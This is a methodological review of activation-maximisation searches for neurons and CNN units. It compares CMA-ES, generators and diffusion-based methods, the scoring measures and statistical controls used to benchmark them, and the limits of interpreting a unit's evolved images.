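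The step size, $\sigma$, could also matter. Wang and Ponce used the same CMA-ES settings for both generators except for $\sigma$, although some DeePSim searches also used the version of CMA-ES restricted to about 500 directions. They tuned BigGAN's $\sigma$ on network units and kept it fixed for all neurons. The best value may differ between a V1 neuron and a PIT neuron, and CMA-ES would be unlikely to correct a poor one within 60 generations. Trying several values of $\sigma$ on the same V1 neurons would be a simple test.

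An experimenter could also measure alignment without running a search, by showing a neuron images generated from random codes and testing how well the codes predict its responses to new images. If alignment is the cause, neurons whose responses are easier to predict from BigGAN codes should also be easier to optimise with BigGAN.

DeePSim is the better choice for V1 and V4 because its searches ended with higher responses there, whatever the reason. In PIT, the final response gives little basis for choosing, and Wang and Ponce recommend using more than one generator so that the experimenter is less likely to mistake a generator's bias for the neuron's preference. If the number of images is fixed, using two generators leaves each search only half of them.

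### Searching with diffusion models and video

Wang and Ponce suggest trying diffusion models next. These models, which now dominate image generation, start from random noise and remove it in stages until a picture remains. A text prompt or an embedding (a vector that summarises an image's content) guides the process. Many of these systems use embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to give similar vectors to images and their captions. A search can use the embedding as its latent code, but the same embedding may produce different pictures unless the experimenter also fixes the starting noise.

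Several recent methods search these spaces without using CMA-ES. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searches for images that produce a chosen pattern in electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) evolves two-second videos for regions of the human brain. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents Vis-Lens, which produces images without a separate search for each one. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) optimises an embedding and then turns it into a picture.

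| | What the method changes | How it finds better candidates | What gives the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CLIP image embeddings | a model of past scores, plus crossover and mutation | mostly a fitted EEG model, with live EEG in one task |
| Tang and colleagues | text prompts built from a list of attributes | a genetic algorithm | a fitted fMRI model |
| Zhao and Wang | codes that represent CLIP embeddings | a move towards a preset point, with no search | a fitted fMRI model |
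| Chen and colleagues | embeddings from a vision-language model | repeated small changes guided by a fitted model | a fitted fMRI model, with a later test in a scanner |

MindPilot searches for images that produce EEG patterns similar to a target image's, rather than images that maximise activation. The optimiser uses a Gaussian process to fit a smooth function to the scores collected so far, and uses that function's gradient in place of the brain's unknown gradient. It also recombines and mutates the embeddings, as a genetic algorithm does. SDXL-Lightning, a fast diffusion model, turns the resulting embeddings into images.

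Most of Li and colleagues' tests used a network trained to predict EEG. When that network was based on AlexNet, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 at the best step. The network's predictions correlated with real EEG at only about 0.33, but the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings is 0.39 by the conservative estimate.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on 10 people, who memorised a target image and then viewed generated images while their EEG guided the search. The participants' ratings of similarity to the target increased over ten steps. When correlating EEG scores with ratings, Li and colleagues excluded four of the ten people because of poor recordings, but gave no numerical criterion. The live EEG result is promising but small. In a separate task, guided by ratings instead of EEG, the search raised the participants'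 ratings of how happy the images made them feel from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A video generator adds motion, which a still image cannot show. NEvo describes each video with a list of attributes, such as subject, lighting and camera movement, and joins the chosen options into a text prompt. A genetic algorithm with a population of 20 keeps the best 30% of prompts as parents, swaps sections between them and changes some options at random. It uses 400 evaluations to find a good still image, then 200 to find the best way to animate it.

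Tang and colleagues scored every video with a model fitted to fMRI recordings, so their results are predicted brain responses. Adding motion raised the predicted response in every region they tested. The gain over the first frame shown as a still was 0.61 (in the model's arbitrary units) in MT, a region that responds to motion, and 0.14 in a region that responds to faces. The genetic algorithm also beat random search. A gradient-based method failed in the same setting, with predicted responses below the average for natural videos.

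The list of attributes makes NEvo's results easy to describe in words, but the search can't go beyond that list. The drawn shapes that neuroscientists evolved before they had image generators were limited in the same way. NEvo needs few enough evaluations that someone could try it on living neurons. Showing 200 two-second videos takes less than seven minutes, although the time needed to generate them could be a problem.

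Vis-Lens does most of its work before anyone asks for an image. Zhao and Wang train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses CLIP embeddings into codes and reconstructs them. During training, an image that produced a response $r$, measured relative to the average, has a target distribution for its code with spread

$$\sigma_{\text{prior}} = \left|\frac{\lambda}{r + \epsilon}\right|$$

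around one of two preset centres, one for responses above average and one for those below. Here $\lambda$ is a scaling constant and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A response of 2 gives about half the spread of a response of 1, so training pulls the images with the strongest responses closest to a centre. To make a new image more exciting, the method moves its code $z$ part of the way to the first centre, $\mu$:

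$$z' = \alpha\mu + (1 - \alpha)z$$

Stable Diffusion, another diffusion model, then turns the result into a picture. With $\alpha = 1$, every code ends up at $\mu$, so the starting image has no effect.

This avoids a search for each image, but it requires a large set of recorded responses in advance. Zhao and Wang used fMRI data from people who had each seen thousands of photographs. Vis-Lens also never tests whether the centre gives the highest response. In their comparison with BrainACTIV, which moves CLIP embeddings along a straight line, each method had the larger predicted increase in three of seven brain regions, and they tied in the other. Vis-Lens was better in all seven when the aim was to lower the response, so it seems more useful for suppressing a region's activity than for finding its maximum. Zhao and Wang did the whole evaluation on a fitted model and tested network units with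 only a few examples.

Of these methods, NeuroVolve has the real-brain test most relevant to activation maximisation. Chen and colleagues optimised embeddings on a fitted model and checked the resulting images with a second model not used in the optimisation. They then showed images designed for the amygdala to new participants in a scanner, and the measured responses agreed with the predictions. This supports the fitted model, but the search did not use measurements from the scanner. Nobody has yet compared a diffusion model with DeePSim on the same living neurons, so it isn't clear whether more realistic or more varied images would produce higher firing rates.

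## Comparing results across methods fairly

A test of diffusion models against DeePSim would need a measure of which search did better, and the choice of measure can change the answer. These are the main ones in use:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | the unit's output or the neuron's firing rate | units with large outputs dominate an average |
| Normalised score | activation divided by the highest that any method in the comparison reached for the same unit | it changes when a method joins or leaves |
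| Relative activation | activation divided by the unit's highest over a fixed set of natural images | a weaker set of photographs gives a higher value |
| Best image | the highest score in the search or in its last generation | a lucky response can win when scores are noisy |
| Final-generation mean | the average response to the last batch | it is lower for an optimiser that still tries varied images |
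| Evaluations to a set level | the images a search needs to reach, say, 80% of its own maximum | a search that stalls early at a low level looks fast |
| Success rate | the share of searches with a significant rise | it depends on the threshold and ignores the size of the rise |
| Run time | seconds per search | it depends on the hardware and on how the computer batches the images |

Raw activation works well for comparing two methods on one unit, but averaging it across units can hide large relative differences. Suppose one method reaches activations of 10 and 95 on two units, and another reaches 5 and 100. Both average 52.5, although the first method's activation is twice the second's on one unit and only 5% lower on the other.

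Relative activation puts units on a common scale and does not change when a new method is added to the comparison, but it depends on which photographs are used as the reference. XDream's image for the goldfish unit has a relative activation of 1.79 against the best of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, but 2.36 against the best of a random 10,000. Xiao and Kreiman also used ImageNet as the reference for PlacesCNN, a network trained on scenes. A collection of scenes might include photographs that activate those units more strongly, which would lower the relative activations.

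A high relative activation doesn't mean the search came close to the unit's maximum. In the 2019 version of their paper, Xiao and Kreiman found higher relative activations in late layers than in early ones, but their tests with better starting images suggest that searches in late layers stopped further from the maximum. The relative activations were probably higher because photographs are a weaker reference for late units.

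Run time is easier to interpret after subtracting the time spent making and scoring the images. In the first of Wang and Ponce's 2022 benchmarks, random search, which does almost no computation of its own, took 17.6 seconds on AlexNet. Subtracting this from the other run times leaves about 87 seconds for CMA-ES and 5 for its diagonal version, a ratio of 16 to 1, compared with less than 5 to 1 before the subtraction.

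### When noise seems to improve a search

In the same benchmark, CMA-ES seems to get better as the responses get noisier because the result of each search is its highest recorded score, which includes the added noise.

Suppose a search tests 3,000 images that all have a noise-free activation of 100. With 50% noise, each score is $100(1 + 0.5\,\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The largest of 3,000 such draws averages about 3.5, so the best score would be about 275, although no image is better than any other.

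In their second benchmark, Wang and Ponce recorded the clean score, and the trend reversed:

| Optimiser and target | Score recorded | No noise | 20% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, early ResNet layer | noisy | 0.478 | 0.599 | 0.809 |
| Random search, early ResNet layer | noisy | 0.213 | 0.252 | 0.361 |
| CMA-ES, AlexNet conv2 | noisy | 0.592 | 0.643 | 0.792 |
| CMA-ES, AlexNet conv2 | clean | 0.770 | 0.626 | 0.545 |
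| Cholesky-CMA-ES, AlexNet conv2 | clean | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.565 |

Random search shows the artefact clearly because it ignores the scores when it chooses new codes, so noise cannot have improved its images. Its score was still 69% higher with 50% noise than with none, the same percentage increase as for CMA-ES.

Noise also lowered the normalised scores of the noise-free searches, because most of the maxima used for normalising must have come from noisy searches. This explains why CMA-ES averaged only 0.478 without noise in the early ResNet layer, even though no other optimiser did better there.

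Wang and Ponce say that recording noisy scores does not change the ranking of the optimisers. This is probably true when the gaps are large, such as the one between CMA-ES and the optimisers that scored half as high. It is less certain when results are close, because an optimiser that tries many images near its best one has more chances to get a lucky score.

A living neuron's response can't be measured without noise, but the experimenter can show the winning images again after the search and average only the new responses. Reusing the response that made an image win would overestimate how strongly the image activates the neuron. With 50% noise per response, averaging ten new responses to an image reduces the standard error to about 16%.

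### What happens when a stronger method joins

Take an invented unit on which method A reaches an activation of 60 and method B reaches 80. Then someone adds method C, which reaches 160:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 60 | 80 | 160 |
| Normalised score before C joins | 0.75 | 1.00 | – |
| Normalised score after C joins | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A's score halves although its image is the same. The gap between A and B also halves, from 0.25 to 0.125, but B's activation is still 33% higher than A's.

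With more than one unit, even the ranking can change. Suppose that on a second unit, A and C reach 100 and B reaches 80. Without C, A averages 0.875 over the two units and B averages 0.90. With C included, A averages 0.69 and B averages 0.65, so A is now ahead. C's result on the first unit reduced the weight of that unit, where B did better than A.

Averaging the logarithm of the ratio between two methods avoids this problem:

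$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{80}{60} + \ln\frac{80}{100}\right) \approx 0.032$$

This makes B about 3% better than A whether or not C is included. The method needs positive activations, which the final layer of a network does not always produce.

Normalised scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. In the final layer of AlexNet without noise, CMA-ES scored 0.814 in Wang and Ponce's first benchmark and 0.733 in their second. The second benchmark also included SphereCMA, which probably raised the maximum used to normalise scores for many units, so the lower score does not mean that CMA-ES found worse images.

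### How a threshold changes the success rate

In their 2026 macaque study, Wang and Ponce report success rates for two significance thresholds:

| Generator | $P < 0.01$ | $P < 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeePSim | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| BigGAN | 55.2% | 67.5% |
| Difference | 18.8 points | 7.8 points |

Wang and Ponce describe the success rates in the second column as comparable, but in the first column alone, searches with DeePSim appear to succeed much more often. Both columns are based on the same responses. The rates differ because 19 of the 154 BigGAN searches had a rise that passed only the lenient test, compared with two of the DeePSim searches. Two of those 19 were in V1, where no BigGAN search had passed the strict test.

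The test is more lenient than its threshold suggests. It compares the first two blocks with the two consecutive blocks that had the highest response, so a long search has many chances to pass. A 30-block search with random responses would pass roughly 5% of the time at the strict threshold and at least 17% of the time at the lenient one, so several of the 19 extra BigGAN successes could be due to chance. Running the same test on searches with random scores would measure this error rate.

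The reported confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. At the strict threshold, Wang and Ponce give 95% intervals of 48.6% to 61.6% for BigGAN and 67.8% to 79.3% for DeePSim. A standard calculation for 154 sessions gives about 47% to 63% and 67% to 80%. The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because many sessions came from the same electrode locations.

A threshold can also affect other results if it is used to choose which sessions enter the analysis. In V4, the final response was higher to DeePSim images than to BigGAN images by 0.98 standard deviations of the paired difference in sessions where at least one search had succeeded, and by 0.76 in sessions where both had. (Both figures follow from the published test statistics.) Requiring both searches to succeed makes BigGAN look better because it removes the sessions in which BigGAN failed. In their 2022 neuron experiments,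 Wang and Ponce used a fairer rule, excluding an experiment only if both searches had failed.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Each method should have the same budget, counted in images. Generations are a poor substitute because they vary in size, so 10,000 images could make 500 generations of 20 or 250 of 40. Repeated showings of the same image count towards the budget, and so do the images that a model-based method needs before its search begins.

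Tuning should also be comparable, which it was not when Wang and Ponce compared CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of tuning, on units left out of the final comparison. Otherwise a method may do well partly because its settings suit those units. On neurons, the experimenter should also mix the images from both methods, so that a shift in the electrode or a drop in the monkey's alertness affects both about equally.

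A noise-driven search replaces the unit's real scores with random ones. Any rise in response must come from the search procedure, for example because it produces higher-contrast images, so this control shows how much of a result would appear without guidance from the unit.

Repeating a search from different random seeds shows how much its result varies by chance. Xiao and Kreiman found a spread of just under 10% between random starts. At that spread, the difference between two methods on one unit has a standard error of about 14% if each method is run once, and about 6% if each is run five times. A 5% lead on a single unit is therefore weak evidence in either case.

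Extra searches on the same unit do not replace extra units, however. The 1,050 searches per optimiser in Wang and Ponce's second benchmark covered only 70 units, with 15 searches on each, but the test of SphereCMA's overall lead treats all 1,050 results as independent. If results from the same unit have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

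where $N$ is the number of searches and $m$ is the number per unit. With an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.5, the 1,050 searches are worth about 131 independent ones.

The pooled test is also less sensitive because it does not pair results by unit, even though both optimisers were run on the same units. A better analysis would average each method's results for each unit, subtract one method's average from the other's, and test the 70 differences. A hard unit lowers both averages, so the subtraction removes much of the variation between units.

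Small differences between methods are the least reliable. In the first benchmark, CMA-ES beat its diagonal version by 0.022 (pooled test, $p = 1.4 \times 10^{-4}$), but in the second, with clean scores, the full, Cholesky and diagonal versions did not differ significantly overall ($p = 0.18$). Large differences are more reliable. In Wang and Ponce's 2026 comparison of DeePSim with BigGAN on network units, 500 pairs of searches gave a $t$ statistic above 24.7 in every layer. Even if the ten searches on each unit were exact copies of one another, $t$ would still be about 7.8.

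### When contrast looks like a better pattern

Because longer DeePSim codes give images with higher contrast, a method that produces longer codes can win without finding a better pattern. SphereCMA fixes the length at 300. In CMA-ES, the final mean code and step size give a typical length of

$$\sqrt{395^2 + 4{,}096 \times 2.31^2} \approx 422$$

If the response were proportional to code length, CMA-ES would get a 41% higher activation from the same pattern. Differences in contrast may therefore have reduced SphereCMA's measured lead on noise-free units.

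The comparison with the genetic algorithm is harder to judge because Wang and Ponce report the final code lengths only for CMA-ES. If the genetic algorithm ended with shorter codes, contrast could account for part of CMA-ES's lead.

On network units, it is easy to check. The researcher rescales both winning codes to the same length $R$ and measures

$$f\!\left(G\!\left(R\,\frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}\right)\right)$$

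for each. If one method still wins at several values of $R$, it probably found a better pattern. On a neuron, this takes a few extra showings of each image. It would not work for BigGAN, where code length also affects the content, so the researcher would have to match the contrast of the images themselves.

A noise-driven search is another useful control for contrast. On network units, it lengthens the codes almost as much as a real CMA-ES search does, so any rise in activation beyond what the noise-driven search produces comes mostly from the image's pattern.

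### Gradient ascent as a reference

Gradient ascent on a network unit seems to set a natural upper limit for an evolutionary search, since it uses the unit's gradient, which the evolutionary search does not have. Wang and Ponce (2026) ran both methods on network units, but they compared the two generators within each method and gave no figure for how far evolution fell short of gradient ascent.

The main optimiser benchmarks do not compare gradient-free methods with backpropagation. Wang and Ponce's 2022 tests included only gradient-free methods. Xiao and Kreiman call one of their methods "finite-difference gradient descent", but it never uses the true gradient, so its results do not show what backpropagation could achieve.

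Even a true gradient would not give a strict ceiling. Write $A_E$ for the best activation that evolution finds and $A_G$ for the best that gradient ascent finds, both with the same generator and the same limits on the code. Then

$$\max(A_E, A_G) \;\le\; \max_z f(G(z))$$

Gradient ascent can stop at a local peak, so the true maximum may be higher than either method's result. Xiao and Kreiman found signs of separate peaks in deep layers. When they mixed the codes of two optimised images for the same unit, the image halfway between them often activated the unit less than either one. Gradient ascent can also fail outright, as it did in Tang and colleagues' video searches.

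A careful researcher would run gradient ascent from many random codes and keep the best result, and would also start one run from the final code of the evolutionary search. Suppose evolution reaches 60, gradient ascent from that point reaches 75, and the best of the random starts reaches 90. The evolutionary search then stopped 15 below the nearby peak, and that peak was at least 15 below the best one. More images might close the first gap, but closing the second would probably require a different starting point or a wider search.

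All of these runs need the same limit on the norm of the code. Without one, gradient ascent on DeePSim codes could keep raising the activation by increasing the image's contrast, and evolution would seem further from the highest achievable activation than it is.

Comparing evolution strategies with gradient ascent on network units can show how much less activation a search reaches without a gradient. The comparison cannot establish a neuron's maximum activation, because gradient ascent on a fitted model finds the model's maximum, which may be higher or lower than the neuron's. Nor can the comparison show which method is more efficient, because one backward pass gives a direction for all 4,096 entries of the code, while showing an image once gives a single number.

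### Reporting checklist

A paper that claims one method beats another should give:

- the raw activations for each unit, along with any normalised scores and the methods or photographs that set the maximum
- whether the scores include noise, and whether they come from the best image or a generation's average
- the number of images each method used, including repeats and any images used to fit a model
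- how the researchers tuned each method, and on which units
- the final code lengths, with a comparison at equal contrast
- the results of noise-driven searches
- the number of units, the number of seeds per unit, and a paired test across units
- every threshold for success or exclusion, and the results under at least one other threshold

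## What the final images do and do not show about a unit

In one of Wang and Ponce's 2026 experiments on macaques, two simultaneous searches on the same site in posterior inferotemporal cortex ended with different images. The DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass, but the firing rates for the two sets of images did not differ significantly in the last two blocks. Someone who saw only the DeePSim image would probably conclude that the neuron detects brown curved surfaces.

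Concluding that a unit detects what its strongest image shows requires four assumptions: the search ended near a peak, other strong images would look similar, a person can tell which part of the image matters, and the same part drives the unit in ordinary images.

### Several images can work equally well

Xiao and Kreiman's searches from different random starts reached similar activations with different images. To find out what lies between two such images, they mixed the codes $z_a$ and $z_b$ in varying proportions:

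$$z(t) = (1 - t)\,z_a + t\,z_b, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

In all four CaffeNet layers tested, the mixed images activated the units much more than most photographs did. The halfway image activated the units less than the images at either end of the mix did, mainly in fc6 and fc8.

Xiao and Kreiman offer two explanations. The images that strongly activate the unit may form separate groups, or they may form one connected group with a curved shape. In the second case, one image can be changed gradually into another along the curve without lowering the activation, but a straight line between them passes through images that activate the unit less. Only the first case means that the unit responds to unrelated kinds of image.

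Lower contrast may also contribute to the dip. If the two codes have the same length and are nearly perpendicular, the code halfway between them is only about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, as long, and shorter DeePSim codes give images with lower contrast. This doesn't readily explain why the dip appeared mainly in deep layers, but rescaling every mixed code to the same length would show whether contrast contributes.

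A final image may also activate the unit less than nearby images do. Wang and Ponce tested nine positions along each axis around the final codes of their BigGAN searches, up to an LPIPS distance of 0.40. The position with the highest response was on average 0.18 from the final image after searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, and 0.25 after weaker searches. The second distance is about what we would expect if the highest response were equally likely at any of the nine positions. The final image of a weak search is therefore poor evidence of what the neuron prefers.

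### What images from two generators have in common

Wang and Ponce argue that the surface and the bird share a local feature, a curved edge, which appears in the bird's neck. For another site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

To look for shared features more systematically, they made attribution masks, which are maps of the parts of the image that best predict the neuron's response. They passed all the images from a search, along with the reference images, through AlexNet and took the activations in conv5, its last convolutional layer. This layer describes an image on a 13-by-13 grid. At each grid position $(i, j)$, they fitted a linear regression to the firing rates:

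$$r_n \approx b_{ij} + \sum_{c} W_{c,ij}\,F_{n,c,ij}$$

Here $r_n$ is the response to image $n$, $F_{n,c,ij}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at that position, and $b_{ij}$ and $W_{c,ij}$ are the fitted constant and weights. The value of the mask at that position is the adjusted $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{N - 1}{N - p - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $p$ is the number of channels. The adjustment is necessary because AlexNet's conv5 has 256 channels. With 1,000 images, a regression on random responses would have an $R^2$ of about 0.26, which the adjustment brings down to about zero.

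Across 84 pairs of searches on the same site, the median correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.004 for different sites. The difference is statistically significant ($P = 6 \times 10^{-7}$), but a correlation of 0.13 corresponds to less than 2% of shared variance. Correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.60 for the same site and from −0.43 to 0.52 for different sites, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

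The paper is not entirely clear about what these correlations measure. The main text describes them as correlations between masks, which would show whether the important regions are in the same place. According to the methods section, Wang and Ponce averaged the regression weights within each mask's largest high-scoring region and correlated those averages. This would show whether the same features predict the response, wherever they are in the image. Correlated weights are better evidence for a shared feature, since two masks could overlap simply because the neuron's receptive field covers the same part of both images.

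The masks show which features predict the response, but these may not be the features that cause it. Images change steadily during a search while the firing rate rises, so a feature that appears by random drift can also predict the response. Adding the generation number to each regression would help separate such features from those that cause the response. Regressions with so many channels also give noisy weights, so 0.13 may understate how much the images have in common.

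The effect was similarly small when whole images were compared. Using features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Wang and Ponce measured an average similarity of 0.414 between the two images for the same site and 0.397 between images for different sites. Given the reported spread, a random same-site pair would be more similar than a random different-site pair only about 56% of the time. Pairs that produced similar response time courses also tended to look more alike (correlation of −0.29 between image similarity and the difference in time course).

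Wang and Ponce conclude that their results favour shared local features over the idea that a neuron represents unrelated things, although they accept that a neuron may still represent unrelated things at certain times in the response. The evidence supports a modest tendency towards shared features across the sites they studied, but it is too weak to establish one for any single site. When a recording came from a group of cells, the two images could have excited different cells in that group.

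### Searching for changes that the unit ignores

Repeating a search finds several images that strongly activate a unit, but it isn't designed to find the most different ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method designed to do this.

The method starts from a reference image $x^*$, usually the strongest image from an XDream search. Let $a(x)$ be the target unit's activation and $h(x)$ a description of the image at an earlier stage, either its pixels or the activations in an earlier layer. To find invariant images, the search tries to make two quantities as small as possible:

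$$-\lVert h(x) - h(x^*) \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad |a(x) - a(x^*)|$$

The search has two objectives, to maximize the distance from the reference image and to minimize the change in activation. To find adversarial images, it reverses both, looking for a small change to the image that alters the activation as much as possible.

The two goals usually conflict, so no single image is best on both. Tausani and colleagues sort each batch of 50 images into Pareto fronts. An image belongs to the first front if no other image in the batch beats it on one goal while at least matching it on the other. They remove the first front and apply the same test to the remaining images to find the second, and so on. CMA-ES then updates its distribution using the top 30% of this ranking. The codes have 4,096 entries, and a close relative of the usual DeePSim generator, trained on a different CaffeNet layer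 (fc7), turns them into images. The starting step size is 1.0, and each search runs for at most 500 batches.

The main test used 77 units in the final layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with ten searches of each kind per unit. When the distance was measured in pixels, the averages were:

| | Invariant images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference image | 271 | 72 |
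| Typical change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Fall in activation | 34% | 111% |

The typical change is the root mean square, calculated from the distance and the 150,528 colour values in each image. A fall of more than 100% means the activation became negative.

"Invariant" is a loose term for images that lose a third of the activation. Tausani and colleagues stopped a search early if at least 90% of a batch activated the unit as much as the best of about 1.2 million photographs. By that standard, an image can lose some of the reference image's activation and still activate the unit exceptionally strongly. But 63% of the pixel-based searches for invariant images on this network reached the limit of 500 batches without meeting the standard. Their final images averaged 85% of the best photograph's activation. The 34% figure also depends on which image the researchers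 chose from the final front, since other images on it trade activation for distance differently.

How the images changed depended on where the search measured distance. Increasing the distance in pixel space mostly changed brightness and contrast. Increasing it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and increasing it in a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. The unit's strongest image alone would not have shown which of these changes the unit tolerates.

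Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people to sort images into 12 categories. People recognised the strongest images for the adversarially trained network about as accurately as photographs. They recognised its invariant images less well, especially when the search had stretched a deeper layer. A clear picture of a cup can therefore be the strongest image for a unit that also responds strongly to images people would not call cups.

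The method also worked on a standard ResNet-50, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, but Tausani and colleagues did not test it on living neurons. At the 50 to 75 images a minute typical of Wang and Ponce's earlier experiments, a full search of 25,000 images would take about five and a half to eight hours. The search would need to be much shorter and cope with noisy responses to be usable in a recording session.

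The image that most activates a unit also does not show what lowers its response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many neurons in V1 and V4 have one feature that excites them and a different one that suppresses them below an elevated baseline rate. That result comes from fitted models, but an evolution strategy could search for a suppressing feature directly by ranking the lowest responses first. The neuron would have to fire at rest, because otherwise many images would tie at zero spikes.

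### Whether people can read the images

Even an image that strongly activates a unit and is typical of the images that do is useful only if people can interpret it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could use such images to predict the activations of channels in Inception V1, an image-classification network. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% without references.

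Experts did no better than lay people, and photographs still helped more than visualisations when the researchers used channels whose visualisations were easy to interpret. The task may favour photographs, because participants can match one photograph to another without working out which feature the two share. But one of the main purposes of explaining a unit is to predict how it responds to ordinary images.

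Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task that tests whether people can identify which part of an image activates a channel. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the channel, and covered a square in each. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. They were right about 67% of the time with either synthetic images or photographs as references, and 60% of the time with none. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have been right 63% of the time.

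The results show no sign that synthetic images are better than photographs for identifying the feature that causes a response, even though they should isolate that feature. Synthetic images are not clearly worse for this purpose either, so photographs seem better for predicting a response but not for locating its cause.

Both studies used images made by gradient ascent, so the percentages don't apply directly to evolved images. A person still has to work out which part of an evolved image matters, though, and DeePSim's textures could make this easier or harder than it is with gradient-made images. The studies also selected the photographs that most activated a unit from tens or hundreds of thousands. An experimenter can show a living neuron only a small fraction of that number, so photographs are a weaker alternative for neurons than they were in these studies.

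### When the image misrepresents normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs. (Several of the same researchers worked on all three of these critical papers.) In one demonstration, they combined a unit $F$ that responds to feathers, a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts, and a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. Their circuit amounts to

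$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\big(0,\; F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and the new unit $A$ responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ responds to doughnuts. The visualisation therefore shows a doughnut, although doughnuts have no effect on the unit in photographs. With such a circuit on every unit in the final layer of Inception V1, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

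This trick does not depend on gradients. An evolution strategy would receive $D$ as the score for each synthetic image and would also evolve a doughnut, if the classifier recognised the generator's images as synthetic. DeePSim's images should be easy to recognise as synthetic and BigGAN's harder, so repeating the search with a second generator might expose the deception.

Their other trick adds a component that stays at zero for every training photograph and becomes active only when the unit's activation far exceeds its natural range. With this component, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. The trick relies on gradient ascent reaching much higher activations than photographs do. Evolved images often activate a unit more than the best photograph too, but a search on a deep or noisy unit may not reach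 a high enough activation to trigger the hidden component.

The results on unmodified networks are more relevant to neuroscience, because nobody designs a monkey's neurons to deceive an experimenter. Geirhos and colleagues compared the units that a visualisation activates in each layer with those activated by photographs of the same class. They report that the network processes the two largely along different paths. These visualisations were also made using gradients, but the comparison needs only activations, so a researcher could repeat it with evolved images on any network whose layers are accessible.

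Geirhos and colleagues also prove that feature visualisation cannot be guaranteed to be reliable if nothing else is known about the network. Changing the search method should not avoid this problem, because the strongest image reveals little about how the unit responds to other images. Suppose a unit's activation is 100 for dog faces and 70 for car wheels. A perfect search would return a dog face and reveal nothing about the wheels. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for studying hidden units, and suggest designing networks whose structure makes it more reliable.

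### Checks before naming a feature

A researcher can start by repeating the search from several random codes and looking for what the final images share. People easily see a common feature once they have decided what to look for, so a blind test is better. Someone who does not know which unit produced which image looks at one final image and tries to pick out another from the same unit. If they cannot do better than chance, the images probably don't support a verbal description of the unit. For a neuron, recording time may allow only two or three shorter searches.

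Repeating the search with a second generator shows whether the supposed feature depends on the kinds of images the first generator tends to produce. If DeePSim and BigGAN both produce an orange-red patch, the patch is more likely to drive the unit than the surrounding bird or texture. The comparison is informative only if both searches reach similar activations.

Next, the researcher should test photographs that contain the feature and photographs that don't, ideally choosing them before seeing any responses. For example, testing whether a unit responds to lawn mowers or to grass requires photographs of mowers on grass, mowers on concrete, grass without mowers, and scenes with neither. A unit that detects mowers should respond to the first two and much less to the others. If the unit responds strongly only to mowers on grass, neither "mower" nor "grass" is the right label.

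Finally, the researcher can remove the feature. Covering part of an image also adds new edges, so the comparison should be with a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image. One way to measure the effect is

$$\frac{r_{\text{control}} - r_{\text{removed}}}{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where each $r$ is an average response. If a neuron fires at 40 spikes per second for the original image, 36 with the control patch, 15 with the feature covered and 5 at rest, the result is $21/35 = 0.6$. Covering the feature then removes 60% of the response above baseline, beyond any effect of the patch itself.

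This test should include photographs as well as the evolved image, because a feature that matters only in the evolved image does not explain the neuron's ordinary responses. Showing three versions of each of 20 images ten times takes 600 presentations, or about 8 to 12 minutes at the usual pace. Adding the feature to images that produce a weak response tests whether it is enough on its own to raise the response. If the response barely rises, the feature may still be necessary.
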